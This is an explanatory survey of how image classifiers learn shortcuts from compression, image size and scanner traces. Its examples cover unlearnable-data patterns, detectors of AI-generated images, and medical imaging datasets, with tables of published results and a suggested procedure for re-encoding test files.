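Some people try to stop others from training on their pictures by adding faint patterns that encode each picture's class. A network trained on these pictures learns the patterns instead of the objects and fails on clean pictures. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) tested whether simple compression of the training pictures defeats twelve such methods. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures for four of them, using the paper's abbreviations.

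| Pattern added to the training pictures | No treatment | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 92.4% | 85.4% |
| EM (slowly varying colour) | 21.1% | 93.0% | 81.5% |
| LSP (coarse coloured patches) | 19.1% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| TAP (fine detail) | 8.2% | 9.1% | 83.9% |
| AR (fine texture) | 13.3% | 34.0% | 85.2% |

Converting the training pictures to greyscale removes the EM pattern almost completely but hardly affects TAP. JPEG compression works against both, but it also removes some useful detail, so accuracy drops from 94.7% to 85.4% even when no pattern has been planted. Networks can therefore learn shortcuts from gradual variations in colour as well as from fine detail. Blur would leave gradual variations in place, so a classifier that tolerates blur may still depend on an artifact, such as a faint tint that one camera adds.

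JPEG compression removes the EM pattern even though the pattern varies slowly. The quality factor was apparently 10, which turns most colour coefficients below about 128 into zero. The EM pattern changes each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, so it can add no more than 64 to any coefficient. JPEG at this setting removes most faint colour patterns, fine or coarse.

Liu and colleagues also checked directly that the networks used the patterns. A network trained on pictures with the EM pattern correctly classified 99.9% of test pictures with the pattern and 16.8% of clean ones. Compressing the patterned test pictures lowered its accuracy on them to 11.9%. For TAP, the three figures were 100%, 11.6% and 11.3%.

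Most of these results depend on a perfect link between pattern and class. When only 80% of the training pictures carried the EM pattern, accuracy on clean pictures was 86.6%, because the network could learn the objects from the remaining 20%. It may still have used the pattern wherever it was present, which accuracy on clean pictures doesn't measure. One could test this by adding the "frog" pattern to clean pictures of lorries and counting how many more of them the network labels "frog".

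## Compression and image size in detectors of AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two labels, real and generated. The real photographs in its training data usually come from web collections such as ImageNet, as JPEG files of many sizes. The generated images usually come straight from a generator that outputs one fixed size, and researchers save them as PNG, a lossless format. File format and image size then correlate with the label, although neither is what makes an image generated.

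In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) list the image formats and sizes in six common datasets. All six store their generated images as PNG files. In five of them, the photographs are all or mostly JPEGs. In the sixth, the photographs are PNG files too, but most were originally JPEGs that had been shrunk to 256 pixels and saved again. Grommelt and colleagues ran their experiments on GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs, most of them at JPEG quality 96, with uncompressed images from eight generators. The generated images are 1,024 pixels wide for Midjourney, 512 for Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion, 256 for GLIDE, ADM and VQDM, and 128 for BigGAN.

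This correlation matters more for a detector than for an object classifier. A cat is still recognizable in a compressed photo. Generated images, however, often look flawless, so a detector has to use faint traces that the generator leaves in the pixels. Compression and resizing can erase those traces and also leave faint traces of their own.

### Compressing real photographs

Grommelt and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 detector on each generator's part of GenImage. Each detector was almost perfect on new images from its own generator and much worse on images from most other generators. When they compressed the test images, accuracy averaged over all pairs of training and test generators was 53.9% at quality 95 and 50.6% at quality 80; guessing gives 50%. The detectors still labelled nearly all photographs real, but they now labelled most of the generated images real as well.

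The detectors may have missed compressed fakes because compression destroyed the generator's traces, not because they had learned to associate JPEG with real images. Independent evidence comes from *CO-SPY* (2025), which compared the average frequency content of 500 real and 500 generated images and found abnormal high-frequency patterns in the generated ones. JPEG compression greatly reduced these patterns, so even a detector that had learned nothing about file formats would miss more fakes after compression.

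Grommelt and colleagues compressed real photographs to separate the two explanations. They took faces from FFHQ, a collection of 1,024-pixel portraits stored as PNG files, and gave them to the detector trained on Midjourney images.

| Photographs stored as | Correctly labelled real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
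| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The faces, the labels and the detector stayed the same, so compression alone moved the answers towards "real". It can't have done this by destroying a generator's traces, because real photographs contain none. Even quality 95, which a viewer would hardly notice, removed nearly three quarters of the detector's mistakes. Damage to a picture normally makes a classifier less accurate, so the improvement is hard to explain unless the detector relies on something that compression changes.

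The detector may be relying on something other than the grid of block edges. JPEG also removes faint fine detail, and a detector that had learned to treat rich fine detail as a sign of a generated image would behave the same way. Blurring the photographs slightly instead of compressing them would help to distinguish these two explanations. The detector also shrinks its input to 224 pixels, so whatever it used must survive a reduction of more than four times. The portraits came from Flickr, so many had probably been JPEGs before someone resized them and saved them as PNG. This doesn't weaken the result, because only the newly added compression differs between the rows.

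### Lost traces and biased answers

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, turned the same idea into a general measure. A detector gives each image x a score C(x) between 0 (real) and 1 (generated). If T(x) is the image after some treatment, such as compression, the score shift is

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

A negative shift in the detector's output is a move towards "real". If compression only hides the evidence, Ricker and colleagues expect the outputs for photographs and generated images to move towards 0.5 from opposite sides, so that their average shifts roughly cancel. If both classes move the same way, the detector is biased. Their overall score, which runs from 0 to 2, adds the average shifts of the two classes, takes the absolute value, and averages the result over several strengths of compression.

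The measure was tested on three detectors with a known training history, a check similar to planting artifacts in the hand X-rays. Each detector learned from 800 photographs that had never been compressed and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX. During training, both classes were compressed at random qualities for one detector, and only one class was compressed, at quality 80, for each of the other two.

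| Compression in training | Average shift, photographs | Average shift, generated | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, both classes | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Photographs only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated images only | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

The last two detectors have opposite biases, but a standard robustness test would show almost the same loss of accuracy for both, because it compresses real and generated images equally and measures only overall accuracy. Ricker and colleagues found the difference by varying the compression of each class separately.

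The overall score can still look like evidence of bias when compression has only removed traces of the generator. Suppose a detector labels an image "real" whenever it finds no such traces. Compression removes them, so the average score of the generated images drops from 0.95 to 0.10, while that of the photographs stays at 0.05. The shifts add up to −0.85, nearly as large as for the third detector in the table, although this detector never learned anything about JPEG. The column for photographs is better evidence, for the same reason as in the FFHQ test. The photographs must start out uncompressed, though, because a biased detector would already score compressed ones near 0, and further compression could barely lower that score.

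Applied to six published detectors and six kinds of treatment, the measure showed strong biases in several of them.

### Image size

An image's original size can reveal whether it is AI-generated, even after the detector has resized every image to 224 pixels. A 256-pixel GLIDE image shrinks by a factor of 1.14, while a typical ImageNet photograph, about 450 pixels wide, shrinks by a factor of 2. The two reductions leave different traces. Resizing also squeezes a photograph that isn't square more along one side than the other. Cropping instead of resizing avoids these traces, but then objects in large images appear larger.

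Grommelt and colleagues tested whether image size affects detectors by sorting ImageNet photographs by width and height and measuring how often detectors labelled each group correctly. They used detectors whose training images all had the same JPEG quality, because the original detectors labelled nearly every photograph as real based on compression alone, which would have hidden any effect of size.

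The detectors did worst on photographs about as large as the generated images they were trained on. The BigGAN detector classified most photographs correctly, but not very small ones, 100 to 150 pixels on a side. The ADM detector did poorly on photographs around 256 pixels or slightly larger, and the Midjourney detector on large ones. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend. Most ImageNet photographs are close in size to Stable Diffusion's 512-pixel images, so size did little to distinguish the two during training and the detector had to rely on other features.

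This evidence is weaker than that from the FFHQ test, because Grommelt and colleagues compared different photographs instead of resizing the same ones. Small ImageNet photographs may differ from large ones in subject, age or sharpness, and some size groups contained very few pictures. But the photograph size at which detection was least accurate changed with the generator's image size, which would be unlikely if subject or sharpness were the cause.

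### Matching compression and size in training

If detectors learn these shortcuts because the training data offer them, removing the differences should help. Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs with a quality factor of 96, compressed an equal number of generated images at 96, and trained new detectors. They then compressed the test images more heavily:

| Quality of test images | Trained on GenImage as published | Trained with all images at quality 96 |
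|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

The new detectors are less affected by compression, but they still lose 12 points between quality 95 and quality 60. They could not have learned to infer the label from the file format, so this loss probably occurs because compression destroys the generators' traces or because heavily compressed images look unfamiliar. Both explanations of the first experiment were therefore partly right.

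They then matched size as well. They used only the three generators with 512-pixel output and only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on both sides. They cropped all the images to 450 pixels and balanced the subjects. These steps cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The table gives accuracy for the ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer, averaged over all of GenImage's generators.

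| Generator used for training | ResNet-50, as published | ResNet-50, matched | Swin-T, as published | Swin-T, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.16% | 83.90% | 74.14% | 85.90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.27% | 83.39% | 74.93% | 86.80% |
| Wukong | 71.61% | 80.93% | 73.20% | 84.80% |
| Average | 71.68% | 82.74% | 74.09% | 85.83% |

The gain of 11 or 12 points is striking because the detectors used less than a quarter of the data. Matching format and size may not account for all of it, since the balanced subjects and the extra crop could also have helped. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion became about 7 points worse at recognising Wukong images. Both generators produce 512-pixel images, so part of the detectors' earlier success on Wukong had apparently come from size.

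Grommelt and colleagues were puzzled that matching compression alone improved results. Every part of GenImage has the same JPEG difference, so a detector relying on that shortcut should have worked across generators. They suggest that a detector without the shortcut has to learn more robust traces. They also suggest that generators trained on JPEG photographs reproduce compression artifacts, each in a different way. The biased detectors may therefore have learned to distinguish real artifacts from those of one generator, which would not transfer to others.

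Many developers instead compress training images at random qualities, which is easier than selecting files. This helps, but the two classes still differ in how they were compressed. If the software compresses half of all images, every photograph is still a JPEG but half of the generated images are uncompressed, so an image without compression traces is certainly generated. Compressing every image removes that clue, but the photographs have then been compressed twice and the generated images once, and a second compression leaves traces that a single one doesn't. Random compression gave good results in the BIAS-ID experiment because neither class had been compressed beforehand.

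### Audits of published detectors

A reader of published results can sometimes spot format bias by checking where the photographs came from. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, tested ten existing detectors on many generators, several of them paired with more than one collection of photographs. One detector, DIRE, measures how far an image differs from a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. These are its AUCs with photographs from COCO, which are JPEGs, and from RAISE, which have never been compressed:

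| Generator | With COCO photographs | With RAISE photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 0.999 | 0.429 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.993 | 0.355 |
| SDXL | 0.995 | 0.471 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.999 | 0.476 |

DIRE goes from nearly perfect to slightly worse than guessing, even though the generator is the same in each row. The collections differ in more than compression, and DIRE also did badly (0.534) with photographs from LSUN, which Cozzolino and colleagues list as compressed. So format is probably the main cause, but it can't be the only one.

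*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) proposes a detector that follows DIRE's setup, in which the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs. To check for format bias, its developers trained the detector again on PNG files only and tested it on PNGs and on JPEGs at quality 95 and 75. It did consistently well, and they conclude that the detector doesn't depend on encoding artifacts. The check shows that the method can work without a format difference, but not whether the detector in the main experiments used one, because that was a different network trained on different files. Testing the original detector on uncompressed photographs would show whether it did.

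Format bias can also distort results for detectors that are not trained on labelled images. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, audited a score based on how much an image changes when it passes through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a network that encodes the image as a small set of numbers and then rebuilds it. Generated images tend to change less. They tested the score on 800 ImageNet photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators, and measured the change with another network, AlexNet or VGG-16.

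| Version of the score | Encoding before the test | AUC, no further compression | AUC, quality 70 | AUC, quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | As published | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet | All files at quality 95 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16 | As published | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG-16 | All files at quality 95 | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

In the first row, the detector seems to improve when the images are compressed. Zhou and Wang explain that the photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression at first changes them less than it changes the generated images. When they saved every file at quality 95 before the test, the rise in average AUC shrank from 0.022 to 0.011. The remaining rise came from BigGAN, whose AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. As one of seven equally weighted generators, BigGAN added 0.014 to the average, while the other six together lowered it slightly.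 BigGAN's images are tiny and the audit enlarged them after compression, so the remaining rise may be an effect of size.

On images without further compression, giving all files the same encoding changed the AUC of the four audited scores by at most 0.010, whereas replacing AlexNet with VGG-16 had changed it by 0.085. Format bias distorted the apparent effect of compression in this audit but not the headline accuracy, so it does not inflate all published results. The audit provides little evidence about detectors like Grommelt and colleagues' ResNet-50, however, because the audited scores were not trained on GenImage's labels and so could not have learned its shortcut. With so few images, changes of 0.01 may also be partly due to chance.

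Real and generated images can differ in compression even when all of them are stored as JPEGs. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) evaluated a combination of detectors on 1,000 FFHQ portraits and 1,000 faces from the generator StyleGAN, all JPEGs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. After a reviewer's question, they checked the quantisation tables of the first 250 files in each class. The photographs all had one table, whose entries sum to 1,483, and the generated faces all had another, whose entries sum to 375. A program could separate these 500 files perfectly by reading only their headers.

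The best detector in the study had an AUC of 0.9961 on these faces, but Singh and colleagues write that they can't say how much of this comes from the generator's traces and how much from compression. The header shows only that a shortcut was available, because the detectors analyse pixels and had learned from other datasets. But the different tables leave different traces in the pixels, and three of the five detector scores come from a model that examines such fine traces.

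The confound also makes Singh and colleagues' second test hard to interpret. On 80 screenshots, the same detector's AUC was 0.456, no better than chance given the small sample. It may have failed because screenshots are unlike faces, or because the screenshots lacked a compression difference that it had used to classify the faces. Saving both classes of faces with the same quantization table and scoring them again would separate these explanations, but Singh and colleagues did not do this.

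### Aligned training sets

Developers can make each fake from a photograph, so that the pair shows the same scene at the same size, rather than collect photographs and fakes separately and then match them. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes several ways to do this. SemGIR generates a new image from the photograph's content, DRCT uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the photograph, and B-Free uses a diffusion model to repaint it. AlignedForensics only passes the photograph through an autoencoder. Many image generators use an autoencoder's decoder as their last stage, so the copy carries some of their traces although it looks identical to the original.

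Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, point out that such pairs can still differ in compression. A JPEG photograph has lost some of its high frequencies, and the autoencoder fills in new ones, so the copy has more fine detail than the photograph. An existing detector, SAFE, recognised 93% of these copies, but far fewer after Chen and colleagues removed the copies' highest frequencies. They take this as a sign that SAFE uses the extra detail as a shortcut. The extra detail could also be a genuine trace of the decoder, which removing the highest frequencies would also erase.

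Their method, DDA, starts with an autoencoder's copy. It replaces the copy's highest-frequency coefficients with those of the photograph, then blends the two images:

x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_copy,

with a random r for each pair. The result differs from the photograph only faintly, and the detector has to learn that faint difference.

*Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared released detectors on nine test collections. The figures are balanced accuracies, the average of accuracy on photographs and accuracy on generated images. STAL is the paper's own detector, built on DDA's training images.

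| Detector | What the training pairs share | GenImage | Synthbuster | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Not paired | 50.3% | 46.5% | 46.0% |
| AIDE | Not paired | 61.2% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| C2P-CLIP | Not paired | 74.4% | 68.5% | 64.7% |
| DRCT | Content | 84.7% | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| AlignedForensics | Content and size | 79.0% | 77.4% | 74.4% |
| DDA | Content, size and fine detail | 91.7% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
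| DDA with a newer base network | Content, size and fine detail | 97.4% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| STAL | Content, size and fine detail | 98.6% | 99.7% | 97.0% |

Synthbuster is a particularly informative test because neither its photographs, which come from RAISE, nor its generated images are compressed. A detector that takes missing compression as a sign that an image is generated would misclassify these photographs, and the best aligned detectors evidently don't. STAL also lost only 2.4 points on GenImage when Li and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality from 100 to 60.

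The detectors also differ in base network and training photographs, so it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from alignment. A newer base network alone raised DDA's average by 4.2 points. The average also includes EvalGEN, which contains no real photographs, so a detector that labelled every image "generated" would score 100% on it. SAFE recognised 1.1% of EvalGEN's images as generated.

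DDA and STAL treat high frequencies in nearly opposite ways. Chen and colleagues remove the high-frequency difference between generated images and photographs because they attribute it to JPEG. Li and colleagues found that the energy in generated images rises again at the very highest frequencies, while in photographs it keeps falling. The rise also appeared when they passed artificial noise through a decoder, and it vanished when they removed the decoder's nonlinear steps, so the photographs' compression can't be its only cause. Training STAL to use this rise increased its average from 94.2% to 97.0%. These frequencies apparently hold traces of both the generator and the photographs' file history, so removing the difference discards some evidence of generation, but keeping it risks letting the detector rely on file history again.

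### Re-encoding files for a fair test

Recent studies standardise their test files before scoring any detector. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves all images through one path with byte-identical quantisation tables. *AIGI-26* (2026), a new test collection, gives photographs and generated images the same eight sizes, copies the pixels into new files without the old metadata, and saves everything at quality 100 with the same reduction of the colour channels. Together with the audits, these suggest a procedure:

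1. List the format, quantisation table, colour subsampling, width and height of every file, and check whether any of them predicts the label.
2. Match the sizes, preferably by selecting photographs that already have the generated images' size. If resizing is necessary, resize both classes by the same factor and with the same software.
3. Copy the pixels into new files without metadata, and save both classes with one encoder, one table and one subsampling setting.
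4. Score the detector on the original and the re-encoded files, and report both results for each generator.
5. Compress each class separately at several qualities, and include photographs that have never been compressed.

Steps 1 to 3 make the final files look alike, but they don't give the images the same compression history. In Zhou and Wang's audit, most photographs had probably been saved at quality 96 before the common save at 95. The counts of their JPEG coefficient values would therefore be uneven, a sign of double compression that the generated images, compressed only once, would lack. A common save at quality 100, as in *AIGI-26*, rounds the coefficients so little that it hides even less of an earlier compression, although resizing the photographs first makes the pattern less distinct.

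Grommelt and colleagues give the two classes more similar compression histories by selecting photographs already saved at JPEG quality 96 and compressing the generated images once at 96. But a photograph may have been saved other times before that. Raw camera files avoid this problem, but there are far fewer of them. Greatly shrinking both the photographs and the generated images removes most traces of earlier compression, but it also removes many of the traces left by the generator.

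Researchers can measure how much evidence of earlier compression remains after the procedure planned for the test files. They would take uncompressed photographs, save half of them as JPEGs at quality 96, leave the rest as they are, and put both halves through the procedure. If a newly trained network can still tell the halves apart, a detector could too, and the test files need further processing.

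## Scanner, resolution and file size in medical image datasets

Hospitals can unintentionally create links between diagnosis and image processing. A patient who has fallen and can't stand usually goes to an emergency department, while a patient with a stiff hip goes to an outpatient clinic, which may have a different X-ray machine. Machines differ in resolution, sharpening, noise and compression, so a classifier can use these differences to help predict the diagnosis, even without using the appearance of the bone.

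Suppose the emergency machine X-rays 400 patients, 40 of whom have a broken hip, and the outpatient machine X-rays 600, 10 of whom do. A classifier that gives every emergency X-ray a high score and every outpatient X-ray a low one has an AUC of 0.71. A researcher can test for this by keeping all 50 fractures and pairing each with an unbroken hip from the same machine. High scores are then equally common among broken and unbroken hips, so the AUC falls to 0.5. A classifier that uses the fracture itself would keep most of its AUC.

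Resolution can differ greatly between scanners. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026), a review of cervical cell datasets, gives the example of two slide scanners, one recording about 0.50 micrometres per pixel and the other 0.23. A cell nucleus 10 micrometres across spans 20 pixels in the first scanner's image and 43 in the second's. Manufacturers also use their own file formats, which compress images differently, and many researchers cut patches out of these files and save them again as JPEGs.

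If a network can identify the scanner from an image, the image contains detectable traces of the scanner. If the scanner also correlates with the diagnosis, a diagnostic network could use those traces as a shortcut. To show that the network relies on them, a researcher has to change the traces while the patient's condition stays the same, and see whether the network's diagnosis changes.

### Hip fractures and X-ray machines

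In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York health system, about 3% of them with a fracture. They shrank and padded each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs. They then reduced the network's 2,048 output values to the ten combinations that varied most between X-rays, and fitted simple statistical models to predict 20 variables from those ten numbers.

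| Predicted from the X-ray | AUC |
|---|---|
| Scanner model (the two most common) | 1.00 |
| Scanner manufacturer (the two most common) | 0.98 |
| Whether the order was marked "priority" | 0.79 |
| Hip fracture | 0.78 |

The AUC of 1.00 doesn't show which cue the model used to identify the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues had given every image the same average brightness and contrast, so it can't have used those. It may have used sharpening, noise or the width of the padded border.

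Of the 19 patient and hospital variables, 15 were associated with fracture. Hospital variables such as scanner, department and order priority predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, and adding the X-ray did not improve this. To test whether the image classifier was using such variables indirectly, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets of 207 X-rays with a fracture and about as many without, and matched the two groups more and more closely.

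| How the groups were matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Not matched | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), so its apparent skill at finding fractures came mainly from the matched variables. The scanner's contribution is unclear because the last step matched many hospital variables at once. Matching on patient variables had also evened out the odds of fracture between the two main scanners, so the scanner may also explain some of the earlier fall in performance.

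The design made this failure likely. The classifier was given the ten numbers that varied most between X-rays, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A thin fracture line affects few pixels and may have had little effect on any of the ten. The training set also had only 572 fracture images.

A different hip-fracture network, built by Gale and colleagues in Australia, passed the same test. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on. Gale and colleagues had trained on about twice as many X-rays, with a higher share of fractures, and had cropped each picture to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The crop removes many traces outside the joint, and the higher resolution keeps thin fracture lines visible, but the two networks differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

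### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of stained tissue. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of over 20,000 scanned slides, has been a standard source of training data for networks that predict tumour type, mutations or survival from them. The slides come from many hospitals, which differ in how they preserve, stain and scan tissue and in the patients they treat.

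Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify the hospital that submitted a slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A network given patients' clinical information instead of slides averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the networks' accuracy.

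Staining is an obvious clue to the hospital, so Howard and colleagues tried several methods of colour normalisation, which adjust each image's colours to a common standard. The AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.850 with every method and every cancer. Converting the images to greyscale reduced it most. Texture measures, based on how often neighbouring pixels have particular pairs of grey levels, also still differed between hospitals. Scanner sharpness or compression could cause this, but so could differences in how staff preserved the tissue. Howard and colleagues did not blur or recompress the slides, so their results don't show how much of the hospital signature is fine detail.

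They then tested whether these signatures inflate the accuracy of other predictions. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the slides into groups, train on some and test on the rest, so slides from one hospital can appear on both sides. Howard and colleagues compared this with a version that keeps all slides from a hospital in the same group, while balancing the label between groups as far as possible. These are some of the AUCs:

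| Predicted from the slide | Hospitals shared | Hospitals kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Mucus-producing subtype, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Across 58 such predictions, the AUC fell by an average of 0.069. Of the 56 that were significantly better than chance with shared hospitals, 20 no longer were. Some of the mutations are rare, so chance may explain part of the fall in AUC for those.

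Unfamiliar-looking slides at new hospitals are unlikely to be the main reason that ancestry prediction fell to chance, because they should also have made visible features harder to predict. Tumour grade in head and neck cancer, which pathologists read directly from the tissue, was predicted as well at new hospitals as at those used in training, and accuracy in distinguishing two main types of breast cancer barely fell.

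Errors on slides from the University of Chicago support the same conclusion. It was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides wrongly predicted African ancestry more often than networks trained without any Chicago slides, as expected if they associated the hospital's slides with African ancestry. However, only three of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry.

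### Pathology foundation models

Many researchers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many slides for general use. The model turns an image of a patch of tissue into an embedding, a list of numbers that a classifier can use as input. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that these models still encode differences between hospitals, even though they were trained on more varied slides.

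de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancers and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre,

with both counts added up over all patches. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the cancer and the centre from the embeddings:

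| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy, cancer type | Accuracy, medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Embeddings with no information would also score about 1, because the cancers and centres make up similar shares of the patches. The index measures the balance between information about the cancer and information about the centre, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.

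The errors are better evidence that the centre affects predictions. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by a vote among their nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that caused wrong answers. If embeddings were unaffected by the centre, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

Later work with more models gave similar results. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues scored 20 models between 0.463 and 0.877 for robustness to the medical centre, and none was fully robust. Correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 models using a new measure, which ranked them in much the same order on each of three benchmarks. Sensitivity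 to the centre therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model.

Comparisons between centres mix the effect of the scanner with those of staining, surgical technique and laboratory routine. Scanning the same glass slide on several machines isolates the scanner's effect, because the tissue and stain stay the same. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used a multi-scanner dataset and found that foundation models still show scanner bias. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, found that two models produced different embeddings of the same tissue across five scanners.

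Different embeddings don't always lead to different diagnoses. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides in which AUC stayed largely stable but calibration (how well a model's scores match the true probabilities) shifted with the scanner. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a second scanner raises every score by 0.10, the AUC on its images is unchanged, but a patient whose score rises from 0.45 to 0.55 now gets a positive result at a threshold of 0.50. A stable AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers don't depend on the scanner.

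The same study found that neither a model's size nor the scale of its training reliably predicted robustness. Kömen and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness to differences between medical centres. The results may differ because more data helps more with variation in staining than with differences between scanners.

### File size in a melanoma competition

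Entrants in a 2020 competition to identify melanoma, a skin cancer, could use information about the image file as an input. The winning entry, described in *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020), combined 18 networks. Four of them received 14 numbers along with the image, including the patient's age and sex and the size of the image file in bytes.

Ha and colleagues, who won the competition, gave four of their networks file size and 13 other numbers along with the image, but their results don't show that file size helped. Two of their networks had the same design and image size and differed mainly in whether they received these numbers. On the hidden test set that decided the competition, the AUC was 0.9302 with the numbers and 0.9299 without. The image-only networks did better overall, and the team kept the other four because a varied set of networks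 gives a better combined score. They did not test file size separately.

File size could be related to melanoma in several ways. A JPEG file is larger if the picture has more pixels or a higher quality factor, but also if it contains more detail, because fewer coefficients round to zero. A lesion with an intricate pattern of pigment may therefore produce a larger file than a plain mole photographed with the same camera, in which case file size carries information about the skin.

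File size may also reveal the clinic. *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition's images, which came from clinics that used SLR cameras, smartphones and dedicated skin-imaging systems. The images range from 307,200 pixels (640 × 480) to 24 million. When choosing among repeated images of benign lesions, Rotemberg and colleagues tried to reduce differences in date and camera type between patients with and without melanoma. They don't report image size by diagnosis, so readers can't tell from the paper whether this also reduced differences in image size.

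Ha and colleagues may have created another link between file size and melanoma by adding images from the 2018 and 2019 competitions, of which 17.85% were malignant, compared with 1.76% in 2020. If typical file sizes differed between the years, a network could have used file size to guess the year, and therefore how likely melanoma was.

None of this shows that the image-only networks used compression. The software gave file size to the other four networks as a separate number, and it resized all images to between 384 and 896 pixels. To check for a shortcut, a researcher could first tabulate width, height and file size by diagnosis within each clinic and year. If these differ between diagnoses, the researcher could then resize or recompress benign lesion images to resemble the melanoma files and see whether the networks' melanoma scores rise.

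### Race and X-ray settings

A single machine can also produce different kinds of image, because staff choose the settings for each patient. A 2024 study by William Lotter found that technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-ray is taken, contribute strongly to race prediction from chest X-rays, according to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026).

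Gichoya and colleagues' networks, which predicted race even from heavily filtered X-rays, could still do so when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital, so differences between machines are not necessary for predicting race. This is compatible with Lotter's finding, since the view and exposure can still vary on one machine. But Gichoya and colleagues also argue that all patients in two of their collections were imaged with the same processes, "presumably independently of race", and Lotter's finding makes that assumption doubtful.

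Neither finding shows that a diagnostic network uses race or the settings associated with it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121 to detect diseases from frontal X-rays only. They then froze the network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal values. They repeated this with three ways of preparing the X-rays and tested the networks on a collection from another hospital. The last column gives the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

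| Preparation | AUC, race | AUC, diagnosis | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Local contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

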